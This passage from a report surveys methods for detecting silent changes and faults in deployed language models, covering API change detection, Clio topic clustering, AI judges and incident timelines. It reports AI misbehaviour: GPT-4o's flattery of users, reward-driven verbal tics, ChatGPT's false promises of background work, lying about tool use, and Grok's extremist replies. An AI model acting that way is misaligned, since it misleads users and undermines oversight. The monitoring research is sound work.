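A follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, ICML 2026), presents a method that doesn't need log probabilities. The method, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), looks for *border inputs*, which are prompts for which the model's two most likely next tokens are almost tied.

A model calculates a score z for each possible token and gives it a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If two tokens are far ahead of the rest and their scores differ by g, the more likely one has the probability

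p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T)).

Suppose an update increases the gap between the two scores by 0.02. Whether anyone can see this in the chosen tokens depends on the original gap and the temperature:

| Gap before and after | Probability of the top token at T = 1 | Probability of the top token at T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0.02 | 50% → 50.5% | 50% → 88% |
| 1 → 1.02 | 73.1% → 73.5% | 100% → 100% |

At a low temperature, an ordinary prompt gives the same token before and after a model update, so it can't be used to detect the update. A border input, where the top tokens are tied, goes from an even split between those tokens to a strong preference. Chauvin and colleagues proved that for small changes, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit for almost any change if the top tokens are tied, and falls to zero if there is a single top token.

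Exact ties should almost never occur, but limited numerical precision creates some. Fluctuations in the served model can also tip a near-tie either way from request to request, so this method benefits from variation that complicates other monitoring methods.

To find border inputs, B3IT sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce different answers. It then collects 50 reference answers to each. To check for a change, it sends the same prompts again and compares the tokens in the new answers with those in the reference answers. The simplest version, the *support-mismatch test*, raises an alarm if a token appears in one set but not in the other. It would do so if the reference answers to a prompt included both "Yes" and "No" and the new ones were all "Yes".

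This test needs enough new answers to avoid false alarms. If an unchanged model is equally likely to give either token, three new answers will all be the same 25% of the time, causing a false alarm, compared with 0.2% of the time for ten. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues used only three new answers per prompt, but they used five prompts and replaced the yes-or-no rule with a score. The score was the total variation distance between the old and new token shares, averaged over the five prompts.

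On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best rival that also used only the output text reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year. When the change to be detected was a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was still 0.87.

The field test searched 93 endpoints for border inputs, found them on 53, and checked those 53 once a day for 23 days. It counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of the changes. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different, larger one. Two other changes affected the same DeepSeek model at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, and may have been similar replacements, since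 Together had announced one for that model on January 23.

The four-day rule makes false alarms less likely, but customers could notice a replacement several days before the monitor confirms it. In a larger search of 131 endpoints, the researchers found no border inputs for 22%. Two of these hid the model's reasoning, so the first token was invisible.

### Changes without an explanation

The two field studies found 45 suspected changes, and a public record clearly explains one of them. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without a list of actual changes, nobody can calculate how many alarms were false or how many changes the monitors missed. The studies also didn't compare the alarms with user complaints, so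 they don't show whether the monitors were faster.

Public documentation often isn't detailed enough to fill this gap. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers and found that eight publish release notes, but these cover new models and prices more reliably than changes to existing models. The same name can also refer to different models over time. "deepseek-chat" referred to ten successive documented releases in 19 months, and only two of the nine providers publish a central list of the versions behind such names. The terms of service of six providers restrict benchmarking or use by competitors in ways that could discourage outside monitoring.

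Hardware changes can also cause alarms. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests every few hours. It converts the answers into embeddings, measures how far they have moved from the baseline, and accumulates the evidence over time. In December 2025 it raised an alarm about an endpoint run by Parasail. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched to another hardware supplier, so the alarm was correct even though the model itself may not have changed.

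Some endpoints may never become stable. In November 2025, the same monitor followed the model Kimi K2 at several providers. Almost every check at DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while none did at the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer. If a provider keeps distributing requests among different machines, a monitor that expects a stable baseline will keep raising alarms, and a real update could go unnoticed among them.

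A finding of no change is also hard to interpret. Kaplan criticises earlier studies of behavioural drift, including Chen, Zaharia and Zou's 2023 comparison of GPT-4 versions, because none reported the smallest change it could reliably detect. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did measure how often the same version gave a different answer when asked again, which was 2.8% for one model and 7.0% for the other.

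### Whether a detected change matters

A very sensitive monitor will detect changes that no user would notice. One step of fine-tuning on one ordinary conversation is an extreme example. A similar case occurred at one Chutes endpoint in the field study of log probabilities, where the tokens' text changed but their probabilities did not. Chauvin and colleagues suspect a superficial change in the software that converts tokens into text.

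Larger statistical differences don't reliably mean larger differences in quality. Gao and colleagues compared the statistical distance between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on programming problems. The distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences (R² = 0.392). In some pairs the distance was large but accuracy was almost equal because both endpoints failed, one with wrong code and the other with nonsense.

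Less sensitive monitors aren't necessarily better at finding the changes that matter. The monitor built by Leshin and colleagues detected replacements of the model and changes to its serving software at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. A harmful change in how a model handles one subject might affect the results of general probes even less. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues (2026) that tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A distance computed from the first token after "x" couldn't have shown what kind of change this was.

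Chauvin and colleagues suggest using the cheap monitor to trigger more expensive investigations. After an alarm, an auditor could test for specific traits such as toxicity or refusal. This would save money on days when nothing changes, but an investigation would start only if the change affected the monitor's results. Shortening a model's answers at busy times, for example, might not change the first token.

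Faults that affect only a small share of requests are especially hard to detect at this low rate of probing. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests at random, an hourly probe will encounter it about once every five days, and one unusual reply among the day's 24 would hardly change the daily average.

### The API and the consumer app

All these methods monitor an API, while most people use a chatbot through an app or website. Of the seven providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample that offer both, none discloses which dated model version its chatbot uses. The chatbot may run a different version from the API, with a different system prompt and safety filters. A change in the API therefore may not affect the app's users, just as the Claude Code faults didn't affect the API.

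Hosts of the same model can also differ. Microsoft's Azure by default runs OpenAI's models with content filters that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI states the numerical precision at which it runs each model. A customer therefore has to probe the host its product uses, with the same settings and system prompt, to learn much about the answers its users receive.

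## What providers find by counting topics and judging conversations

A model's provider has the live traffic that outside auditors lack. Anthropic and OpenAI have both counted topics or words in their users' conversations, and OpenAI has also had AI judges read them. These analyses found real changes in model behaviour, but in the best-documented case users had complained before the counting began.

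### Rates per thousand answers

The simplest monitor has a fixed list of words or topics and tracks how many answers contain each one. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, define the measure as

share = answers that contain the pattern / all eligible answers,

with a separate calculation for each model, language and subject area. Multiplying the share by 1,000 gives the rate per thousand answers.

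The share of answers that contain a word depends on the operator's choices, such as whether to count "goblins" as "goblin", and on how long the answers are. If a word makes up one in 10,000 words and answers average 200 words, about 20 answers per thousand contain it. If an update doubles the length of the answers, the rate rises to about 39 per thousand, even though the word is no more common in the text. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting answer length as well.

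Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports topic rates from 250,000 conversations in one week. Of every thousand US conversations, 57.5 touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 5.1 concerned elections or voting. Only 0.1 included a question about whom or what to vote for, and 0.02 broke the company's election rules.

If the whole sample was American, that last rate amounts to five conversations. With five expected, ten or more would turn up by chance in about 3% of weeks, so even a doubling would be hard to tell from noise. The sample would contain about 1,275 conversations about elections, enough to show a 15% rise clearly.

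On their own, these rates measure input drift, meaning changes in what users ask about. Anthropic expects the political share to grow as Election Day approaches, whatever the model does. To detect a change in the model's behaviour, the provider has to split the counts by model version and by user segment, such as language, product or chosen settings, and compare answers to similar requests. The comparison between versions is most reliable when the provider assigns users to them at random, because users who choose the newest model themselves may also ask harder questions.

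A fixed list keeps the numbers comparable from week to week, but it leaves out any topic that nobody thought to include.

### How Clio discovers topics

Anthropic built a system called Clio to find topics without a list. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, illustrate it with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In one of them, a user asks how to make a father character for a modified version of the game Minecraft. Clio processes such a conversation in these steps:

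1. Claude answers a fixed question about the conversation, such as what the user wants, and leaves out private details. Here it writes that the user wants help creating a father character. Ordinary code adds simple facts such as the number of turns.
2. Clio computes an embedding of this summary.
3. The k-means algorithm groups similar summaries, often into thousands of clusters.
4. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
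5. Claude reads a sample of summaries from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a description. The Minecraft request ends up under video game development.
6. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals private information.
7. Claude arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad subjects down to the individual clusters.

The analyst sees titles, descriptions and counts, but not the conversations. The interface can also colour each cluster by its growth rate or its share of refusals, and show how a cluster's make-up has changed over time.

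Clio can group conversations by what the user wants, so an operator could use it to compare refusals within a cluster before and after an update. Tamkin and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

They estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, or about $0.0005 per conversation. Nearly all of that paid for reading and summarising the conversations. At that price, a service with 100 million conversations a day would pay about $49,000 a day to process all of them and $490 to process 1%.

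### How accurate the topics are

To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on subjects from 20 known categories. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy was 84%. The researchers attribute part of the gap to Claude's evasiveness, which also made the test conversations worse, and part to overlap between the categories.

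People also checked the individual steps on real traffic and judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. The errors mostly came from long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left out some of those subjects. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there.

Constant errors make a rise in a topic's share look smaller, but they don't hide it from a monitor that looks for changes. Suppose a topic's true share doubles from 1% to 2%, and the 6% of wrong assignments spread evenly over the other 19 categories. The measured share then rises from 1.25% to 2.19%, an increase of 75% instead of 100%.

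The published accuracy figures apply only to topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns against citing them for questions about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which the original tests did not validate. Such questions can also produce misleading answers. If researchers ask Claude to criticise every conversation, it will find fault with each one, and the resulting titles tend to overstate the problem. For example, ordinary agreement with a user may be labelled "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic advises researchers to give Claude an explicit way to answer that nothing was wrong.

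Clusters are also unreliable for measuring how common a topic is. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and a change in how Claude words its summaries can split one topic into several. A cluster that shrinks from one week to the next may have shrunk only because some of its conversations moved to a neighbouring cluster. Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories for these measurements, and suggests using the clusters to learn what each category contains. In practice, clustering would supply candidates for the fixed list.

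### What Clio has found

Most of Clio's published findings concern users. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the cluster revealed a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Anthropic also used Clio to look for risks it hadn't anticipated, both before the 2024 US elections and after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024.

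Tamkin and colleagues came closer to checking the behaviour of an AI system when they asked Claude to rate how concerning each conversation was and compared the ratings with the output of Anthropic's automatic safety classifiers. Across clusters, the two had a correlation of 0.71. Where the two disagreed, the researchers found systematic mistakes. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they often flagged harmless requests for help with a résumé or with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. A list of suspected faults would probably not have included the mistake about Dungeons & Dragons.

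Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for rare events, because it needs many similar conversations to form a cluster. Clio also hides groups below a minimum size. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on Clio's privacy, gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. In a sample of 250,000, that would hide any pattern that occurs in fewer than one conversation in 5,000. Anthropic removes the minimum for safety investigations by a small group of authorised staff. The company plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially for studies it shares with outsiders.

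### Clio in 2026

Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial in which three outside groups each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. For one group, the AI evaluation organisation METR, Anthropic analysed coding sessions from before and after the release of a new Claude model so that METR could compare usage. The groups received only totals and cluster descriptions.

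METR had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, then compared the estimate with the actual time. Early results suggest that newer models save users more time. This is the closest Anthropic has come to publishing a before-and-after comparison of live traffic. But it measures a gradual improvement rather than a fault, and it depends on Claude's estimates. Users may also have given newer models different tasks.

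The trial showed that it can take a long time to turn a new question into a reliable measurement. The results are sensitive to wording, and researchers can't read the conversations to check whether Claude understood the question. Anthropic's own staff refine their questions over weeks. The outside groups tested their questions on WildChat, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one question from a group at the University of Oxford because it suspected that faulty wording had distorted them.

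### The goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked the model for verbal tics, which are words and phrases it repeats needlessly. A safety researcher had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in ChatGPT's answers and asked colleagues to add both words to the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%.

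The creatures usually appeared in metaphors, and one "little goblin" in an answer did no harm. OpenAI didn't find the numbers especially alarming at the time. It has published only percentages, so outsiders can't tell how many answers contained the words.

A few months later, after the release of GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a much larger rise. This time OpenAI split the count by user segment. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the system prompt for one option, "Nerdy", included instructions to use playful language and show enthusiasm for the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin".

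These two figures imply that Nerdy answers mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other answers did:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

The concentration made an outside cause unlikely, since OpenAI expected an internet trend to spread more evenly across users. It also narrowed the engineers' search. They looked at answers from *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model receives rewards for good answers. Using Codex, the company's coding agent, they compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality had scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

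A third of the mentions came from users who had not chosen Nerdy. OpenAI tracked answers with and without the Nerdy prompt during training and found that the words spread at nearly the same relative rate in both. It attributes this to a feedback loop. The reward favoured a playful style, some of the rewarded answers mentioned creatures, and OpenAI then used answers written by the model as examples in later training.

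OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures fell in GPT-5.4's reasoning version. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the engineers found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested the model in Codex. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that users discovered the instruction before the company explained it.

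### What slicing shows

Splitting the data by segment can show where a change is concentrated, which a total can't. It also guards against misleading totals, as with the pharmacy's refusals in flu season. If Nerdy's share of answers had doubled to 5%, the overall rate of "goblin" would have risen by about 66% even with no change in the model.

A problem can extend beyond the segment with the most mentions. A monitor that counted goblins only in answers from the Nerdy personality would have missed their return in GPT-5.5, after OpenAI had retired that personality. Splitting the counts by model version as well was necessary to see that the habit had continued after its source was gone.

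Both splits used information that a provider can easily record with each answer. A fault that depends on something the provider doesn't record, such as a user's profession, would remain diluted in the total.

### Who chooses the word

A monitor that already counted "goblin" could have detected a 175% rise within minutes at a large service, assuming the normal rate of one in 10,000 answers from the earlier example. But the word wasn't on the list until a researcher happened to notice it, and the check began only because users had complained about the model's tone.

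Providers could instead use the data to find which words to track. Wu and colleagues describe a study by Kobak and colleagues that tracked *excess vocabulary*, words that appear more often than expected from earlier texts, in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts. From the excess, the study estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. A provider could similarly compare output from an old model's last weeks with output from a new model's first weeks, and rank all words by how much their rates had grown. "Goblin" would probably have stood out, because its rate was 2.75 times the earlier one.

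Wu and colleagues, like Pope and colleagues, recommend testing the candidates on a separate sample. Even then, many genuine rises would be harmless. When OpenAI searched its training data for other creatures, it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

Wu and colleagues therefore propose a second rate, which counts only answers in which a reader judges the word unnecessary. If 50 of 100,000 answers mention frogs and 45 of those concern biology or cooking, the second rate is 5 per 100,000. Leaving out conversations in which the user mentioned the creature first would approximate this rate with less work. It would also remove input drift, such as from a popular new game about goblins.

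Word counts work best for faults that produce the same words or phrases each time. They work less well when a model becomes overconfident or promises work it can't do, because the wording may differ every time.

### AI judges and unhappy users

OpenAI has tested a way to find such faults without naming them first. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), reasoning models searched old ChatGPT conversations for those in which the user became more upset or discouraged. The models then judged whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change, quoted evidence from the text, and clustered the diagnoses to find common themes.

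Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Examples include a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows when the request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT's repeated promises to do background work that it had no means of doing. In another conversation, the assistant ended eight consecutive messages by asking permission to continue when it could have taken the next step. Each question was harmless on its own, and the pattern was visible only over the whole conversation.

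The link with mood makes the search more efficient but far from complete. Sheahan doesn't give the underlying rates, so suppose that mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and that 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. A judge that reads only the first group would find twice as many violations per conversation as it would in the rest. But even if it made no mistakes, it would find only 18% of all violations, because most occur in the much larger group where mood doesn't worsen.

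Some finds were also lucky. One user asked for help rewriting a message begging someone for a gift card, possibly as part of a romance scam. The judge flagged the conversation because it wrongly attributed the distress in the message to the user.

Faults that please users, such as GPT-4o's flattery, are the most likely to escape detection because users probably won't complain about them. Wu and colleagues cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 participants, in which advice that validated people's actions made them less willing to repair a conflict. Participants still preferred the assistants that gave this advice.

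### Known differences between versions

To check the method, Sheahan compared the judges' diagnoses for three models. Problems with GPT-5 were more likely to concern its tone, which was less colloquial than GPT-4o's, but GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements. GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5 and was more honest and accurate. The differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

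The judges' results also matched what users had written on social media and what OpenAI had stated in its release notes. This agreement is good evidence that the judges respond to real differences between models. It doesn't show that they would have found the differences first, because the analysis ran offline on historical conversations. Sheahan also doesn't report how many conversations the judges needed to detect each difference.

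A separate test compared the judges' ratings with those of human experts, who labelled how serious each problem was in conversations from live traffic and from people who had deliberately provoked bad behaviour. GPT-5 had a higher F1 score than o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, and o3 had a higher score than its predecessor o1, mainly because the newer models found more of the real problems. The newer models also had better *calibration*, which here means that their severity ratings agreed more closely with the experts' labels.

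The test contained far more problems than ordinary traffic does, so its scores would overstate how well a live monitor would perform. For example, if a judge catches 80% of bad conversations and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, 94% of its flags are correct when half of the conversations are bad, but only 14% are correct when 1% are bad.

### Cost, delay and dependence on users

The three approaches differ most in what has to happen before they can find anything:

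| | Counting listed words | Clio | OpenAI's AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it find an unnamed problem? | No | Yes, if many conversations share it and the question brings it out | Yes, if it worsens users' mood |
| Cost | Almost nothing per answer | About $0.0005 per conversation at 2024 prices | Unpublished, but a reasoning model reads each conversation |
| Earliest result | Minutes after the answers | After a batch run, plus weeks of work on a new question | After users have reacted and a batch run has finished |
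| Must users react first? | No, but complaints prompted the goblin count | No | Yes, within the conversation |

Judging a conversation with 1,000 tokens of written reasoning would cost about 2 cents at the 2024 price of the larger model that named Clio's clusters, roughly 40 times as much as a Clio summary. OpenAI has since described a method called LASER, in which simple classifiers choose which conversations to send to a reasoning model.

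Thousands of users may express annoyance to the assistant before one of them publicly posts a reproducible example, so a judge that ran every hour could still raise an alarm before the first credible report. Whether it would in practice is unknown. Neither company has published an alarm threshold, a false-alarm rate or a detection delay for these analyses.

A provider could also combine the methods. Judges or clusters could discover a habit such as the repeated requests for permission, and a counter that needs little compute could then detect any new rise in it without waiting for anyone to become annoyed.

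### Judging a new model on old conversations

OpenAI has also removed the need to wait for users to try a new model, at least when checking for changes to the model itself. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take the opening part of conversations that users had with an earlier model and have the new model write the next answer. Both models respond to the same requests, which rules out input drift.

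OpenAI applied this method to about 1.3 million de-identified conversations with models from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 listed kinds of undesired behaviour, such as lying about using tools, and also searched for new ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulation correctly predicted whether error rates would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

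The simulation covers only the next answer, so it can miss habits that become a nuisance over many turns. A provider would also have to send the conversations through the complete product to catch a fault in the system prompt, the routing or the product code. Providers still need to monitor live traffic for changes that engineers make after the release.

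## Incident reports and who noticed first

Complaints prompted OpenAI to start counting how often its models mentioned goblins, and they also helped reveal most of the well-documented faults at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. None of the three has published the time of an automatic alarm for the incidents below, so outsiders can't calculate a lead time. But the companies have disclosed when the changes that caused the faults went live and, in most cases, when they reversed them.

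In this table, an acknowledgement is the company's first known public statement that answers had gone wrong, and a fix is when the fault ended for most users. Both times are measured from the change.

| Change | Layer | Affected share | First known signal | Time to acknowledgement | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery, April 24–25, 2025 | Weights | Everyone using GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Testers' doubts before the launch | Within a week | 3 days (partial), about 5 days (complete) |
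| Grok on South Africa, May 14, 2025 | System prompt | Unknown | Users' posts the same day | About 40 hours | Unknown, probably hours |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 7, 2025 | Code that supplied old instructions | Unknown | Unknown | About 17 hours | 16 hours |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers, August 5, 2025 | Routing | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% at the worst hour | User complaints | 4 to 5 weeks | 30 days, longer on some platforms |
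| Corrupted characters in Claude's answers, August 25, 2025 | Server configuration | Unknown | Unknown | 4 days (Opus 4.1) | 2.4 days (Opus 4.1), 8 days (Sonnet 4) |
| Claude's most probable token dropped, August 25–26, 2025 | Sampling | Unknown | User complaints | 1 to 2 weeks | 10 days (Haiku 3.5), 18 days (Opus 3) |
| Less reasoning in Claude Code, March 4, 2026 | Product setting | Unknown | User complaints | 50 days at most | 34 days |
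| Lost reasoning in Claude Code, March 26, 2026 | Product code | Unknown | User complaints | 28 days at most | 15 days |
| Length limit in Claude Code, April 16, 2026 | System prompt | Unknown | An evaluation during the investigation | 7 days at most | 4 days |

### A flattering update that passed its tests

OpenAI rolled out its GPT-4o update over a Thursday and Friday. Staff watched usage data and user feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was behaving badly. Besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

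OpenAI hasn't disclosed which signal was decisive. The earliest known warning came before the launch, when some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI trusted its standard tests and the approval of trial users instead.

User ratings were an especially poor check on this update because OpenAI had also used them to train the model. The company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery under control. Training a model on user ratings tends to improve its ratings, so a monitor of the thumbs-down rate would probably have triggered no alert or even shown an improvement.

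OpenAI intended the update to change the model, and a general detector of changes in style or embeddings might have flagged it, since testers did notice a new tone. But such a detector would presumably have flagged all five major updates that OpenAI had made to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. To pick out the harmful part of an intended change, OpenAI needed a score for flattery. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the release process did not include a flattery score.

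Suppose an AI judge had checked whether each answer endorsed a bad idea or encouraged an unhealthy emotion, and the share of answers that did so rose from 5% to 10%. By the formula for detection delay, a detector set to raise one false alarm per billion answers would have needed about 1,000 judged answers to detect the rise. The trial before the launch could easily have supplied that many.

OpenAI has since added tests for flattery to its release process. It also promised to let problems with personality, reliability or deception block a launch even when the metrics look good, to give more weight to testers' impressions, and to offer some updates to volunteers first. Because the new tests address a fault that had already occurred, the plan still relies mostly on people to notice faults that nobody has named yet.

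### Grok brings up South Africa

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone at xAI changed the system prompt of the Grok account that answers questions on the social network X. According to the company's statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the change told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic and bypassed the usual review.

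Grok then started discussing an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics. Grok supplied them, then discussed attacks on white farmers. A reporter easily reproduced the fault for Gizmodo's *Grok AI Is Replying to Random Tweets With Information About White Genocide* by replying "@grok is this true?" to an old post about a puppy. Grok's reply brought up the same subject. By 6:45 p.m. Eastern time, X had deleted that reply and many others.

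The behaviour lasted a few hours. xAI first commented publicly on Thursday evening, about 40 hours after the change, according to a summary of NBC's coverage in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1072*. xAI hasn't explained how it learned of the problem. It was more open about a similar case in February, when an employee had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes an xAI engineer who wrote that the company reverted that change "as soon as it was pointed out by the users".

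A word count suits the May 14 fault better than any other fault in the table, and even outsiders had enough data to run one. For *Asking Grok*, a study of how people use Grok, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) sampled 452,045 of its public replies from March 7 to May 28, 2025, or about 227 an hour. Their sample gives a realistic volume for a calculation.

Nobody has published the affected share, so suppose that a word such as "Boer", from a song that Grok kept citing, normally appears in one reply in 10,000. This is how long a monitor of that sample would take at one false alarm per billion replies:

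| Share of replies with the word after the change | Monitor of this word only | Monitor of 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 replies, 9 minutes | 54 replies, 14 minutes |
| 1% | 570 replies, 2.5 hours | 890 replies, 4 hours |

xAI had access to every reply, so it could have detected the change sooner. It didn't need to foresee the subject either, because counting every common word adds little to the delay.

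Broad subject labels would have worked much less well. Bobek and colleagues used a language model to sort conversations into nine subjects, and 38% concerned politics. If a random tenth of all replies had turned political, that share would have risen to about 44%. Detecting the rise would have taken around 2,600 replies, or more than 11 hours at their sampling rate.

Input drift makes this fault harder to detect, because users were probably asking Grok about South Africa more often anyway. The Trump administration had just admitted a group of white South Africans as refugees, and Musk had shared a video about murdered farmers the day before the fault. A monitor could allow for this by counting the word only in conversations where no user had mentioned South Africa. The normal rate in those conversations would be close to zero, so the reply about baseball would stand out.

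The monitor also has to run while the fault is happening. Bobek and colleagues excluded conversations from their analysis if they couldn't retrieve the question or the reply, for instance because somebody had deleted it. Anyone who counts the surviving posts today will therefore underestimate the fault.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

After the May incident, xAI published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, promised stricter reviews of changes, and announced a 24-hour team to watch for bad answers that automated systems missed, but Grok was praising Hitler less than eight weeks later.

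In a later statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company traced this to a code change at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The change brought back old instructions that xAI had meant to retire. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering. As a result, Grok wrote extremist replies in threads with extremist posts. xAI switched it off after 16 hours.

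xAI's wording leaves open who noticed first. Staff "observed undesired responses" on the morning of July 8 and began to investigate. That evening, however, Grok's account posted that the company had acted "since being made aware of the content" and credited X's millions of users with helping it to identify problems quickly, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported.

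Counting "Hitler" would have been a reasonable alarm, again only in threads where users hadn't brought him up. "MechaHitler", Grok's new name for itself, would have been better, because its normal rate was practically zero. But users soon started asking about both, so a simple count would have mixed the fault with the public's reaction to it.

A toxicity score is the more general option. In *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) applied one to Grok's replies in 182,707 public threads from March to October 2025, a period that includes both incidents. They scored the replies afterwards and for another purpose, but their work shows that such scoring was feasible on Grok's traffic. They also found that users could get toxic replies from Grok by setting a hostile tone for it to copy, so a monitor would have needed to compare replies in hostile threads with earlier replies in equally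 hostile ones.

Some of the worst replies might still have scored low. Grok used the phrase "every damn time" about people with Jewish surnames. The phrase refers to an antisemitic meme but contains only a mild swear word. A count of common three-word phrases might have detected it.

It's also unclear how much sooner a monitor could have caught the problem. An automatic alarm could have woken somebody in the night if Grok's replies turned hateful soon after the change. But if the first hateful reply came in the morning, the staff may have seen it almost as soon as a monitor would have.

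In July, members of Congress asked xAI which of the checks promised in May it had put in place, and whether tests before the update had given any warning (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). Publishing the prompt may have been of little help, because the faulty instructions reached Grok through another piece of code. After the incident, xAI removed that code, published the new prompt and said that it had begun to block hate speech before Grok posts it. Such a filter can also serve as a monitor, since a sudden rise in blocked replies is a sign that something has changed.

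### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Grok's replies on X are public, so thousands of people could compare them. Most conversations with Claude are private, so when three separate faults affected it in August 2025, each user saw only the effects on their own conversations.

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes how, on August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began to reach servers meant for an upcoming million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once). At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its machines sent many more to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. The routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server. About 30% of Claude Code's users had at least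 one message misrouted.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. It started to investigate only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. On August 29 negative reports rose sharply. Anthropic had no established way to match such a rise with recent changes to its systems, so nobody immediately connected the rise with the routing change made that day. The connection would have been slightly misleading anyway, because the change had only amplified a fault that was already more than three weeks old.

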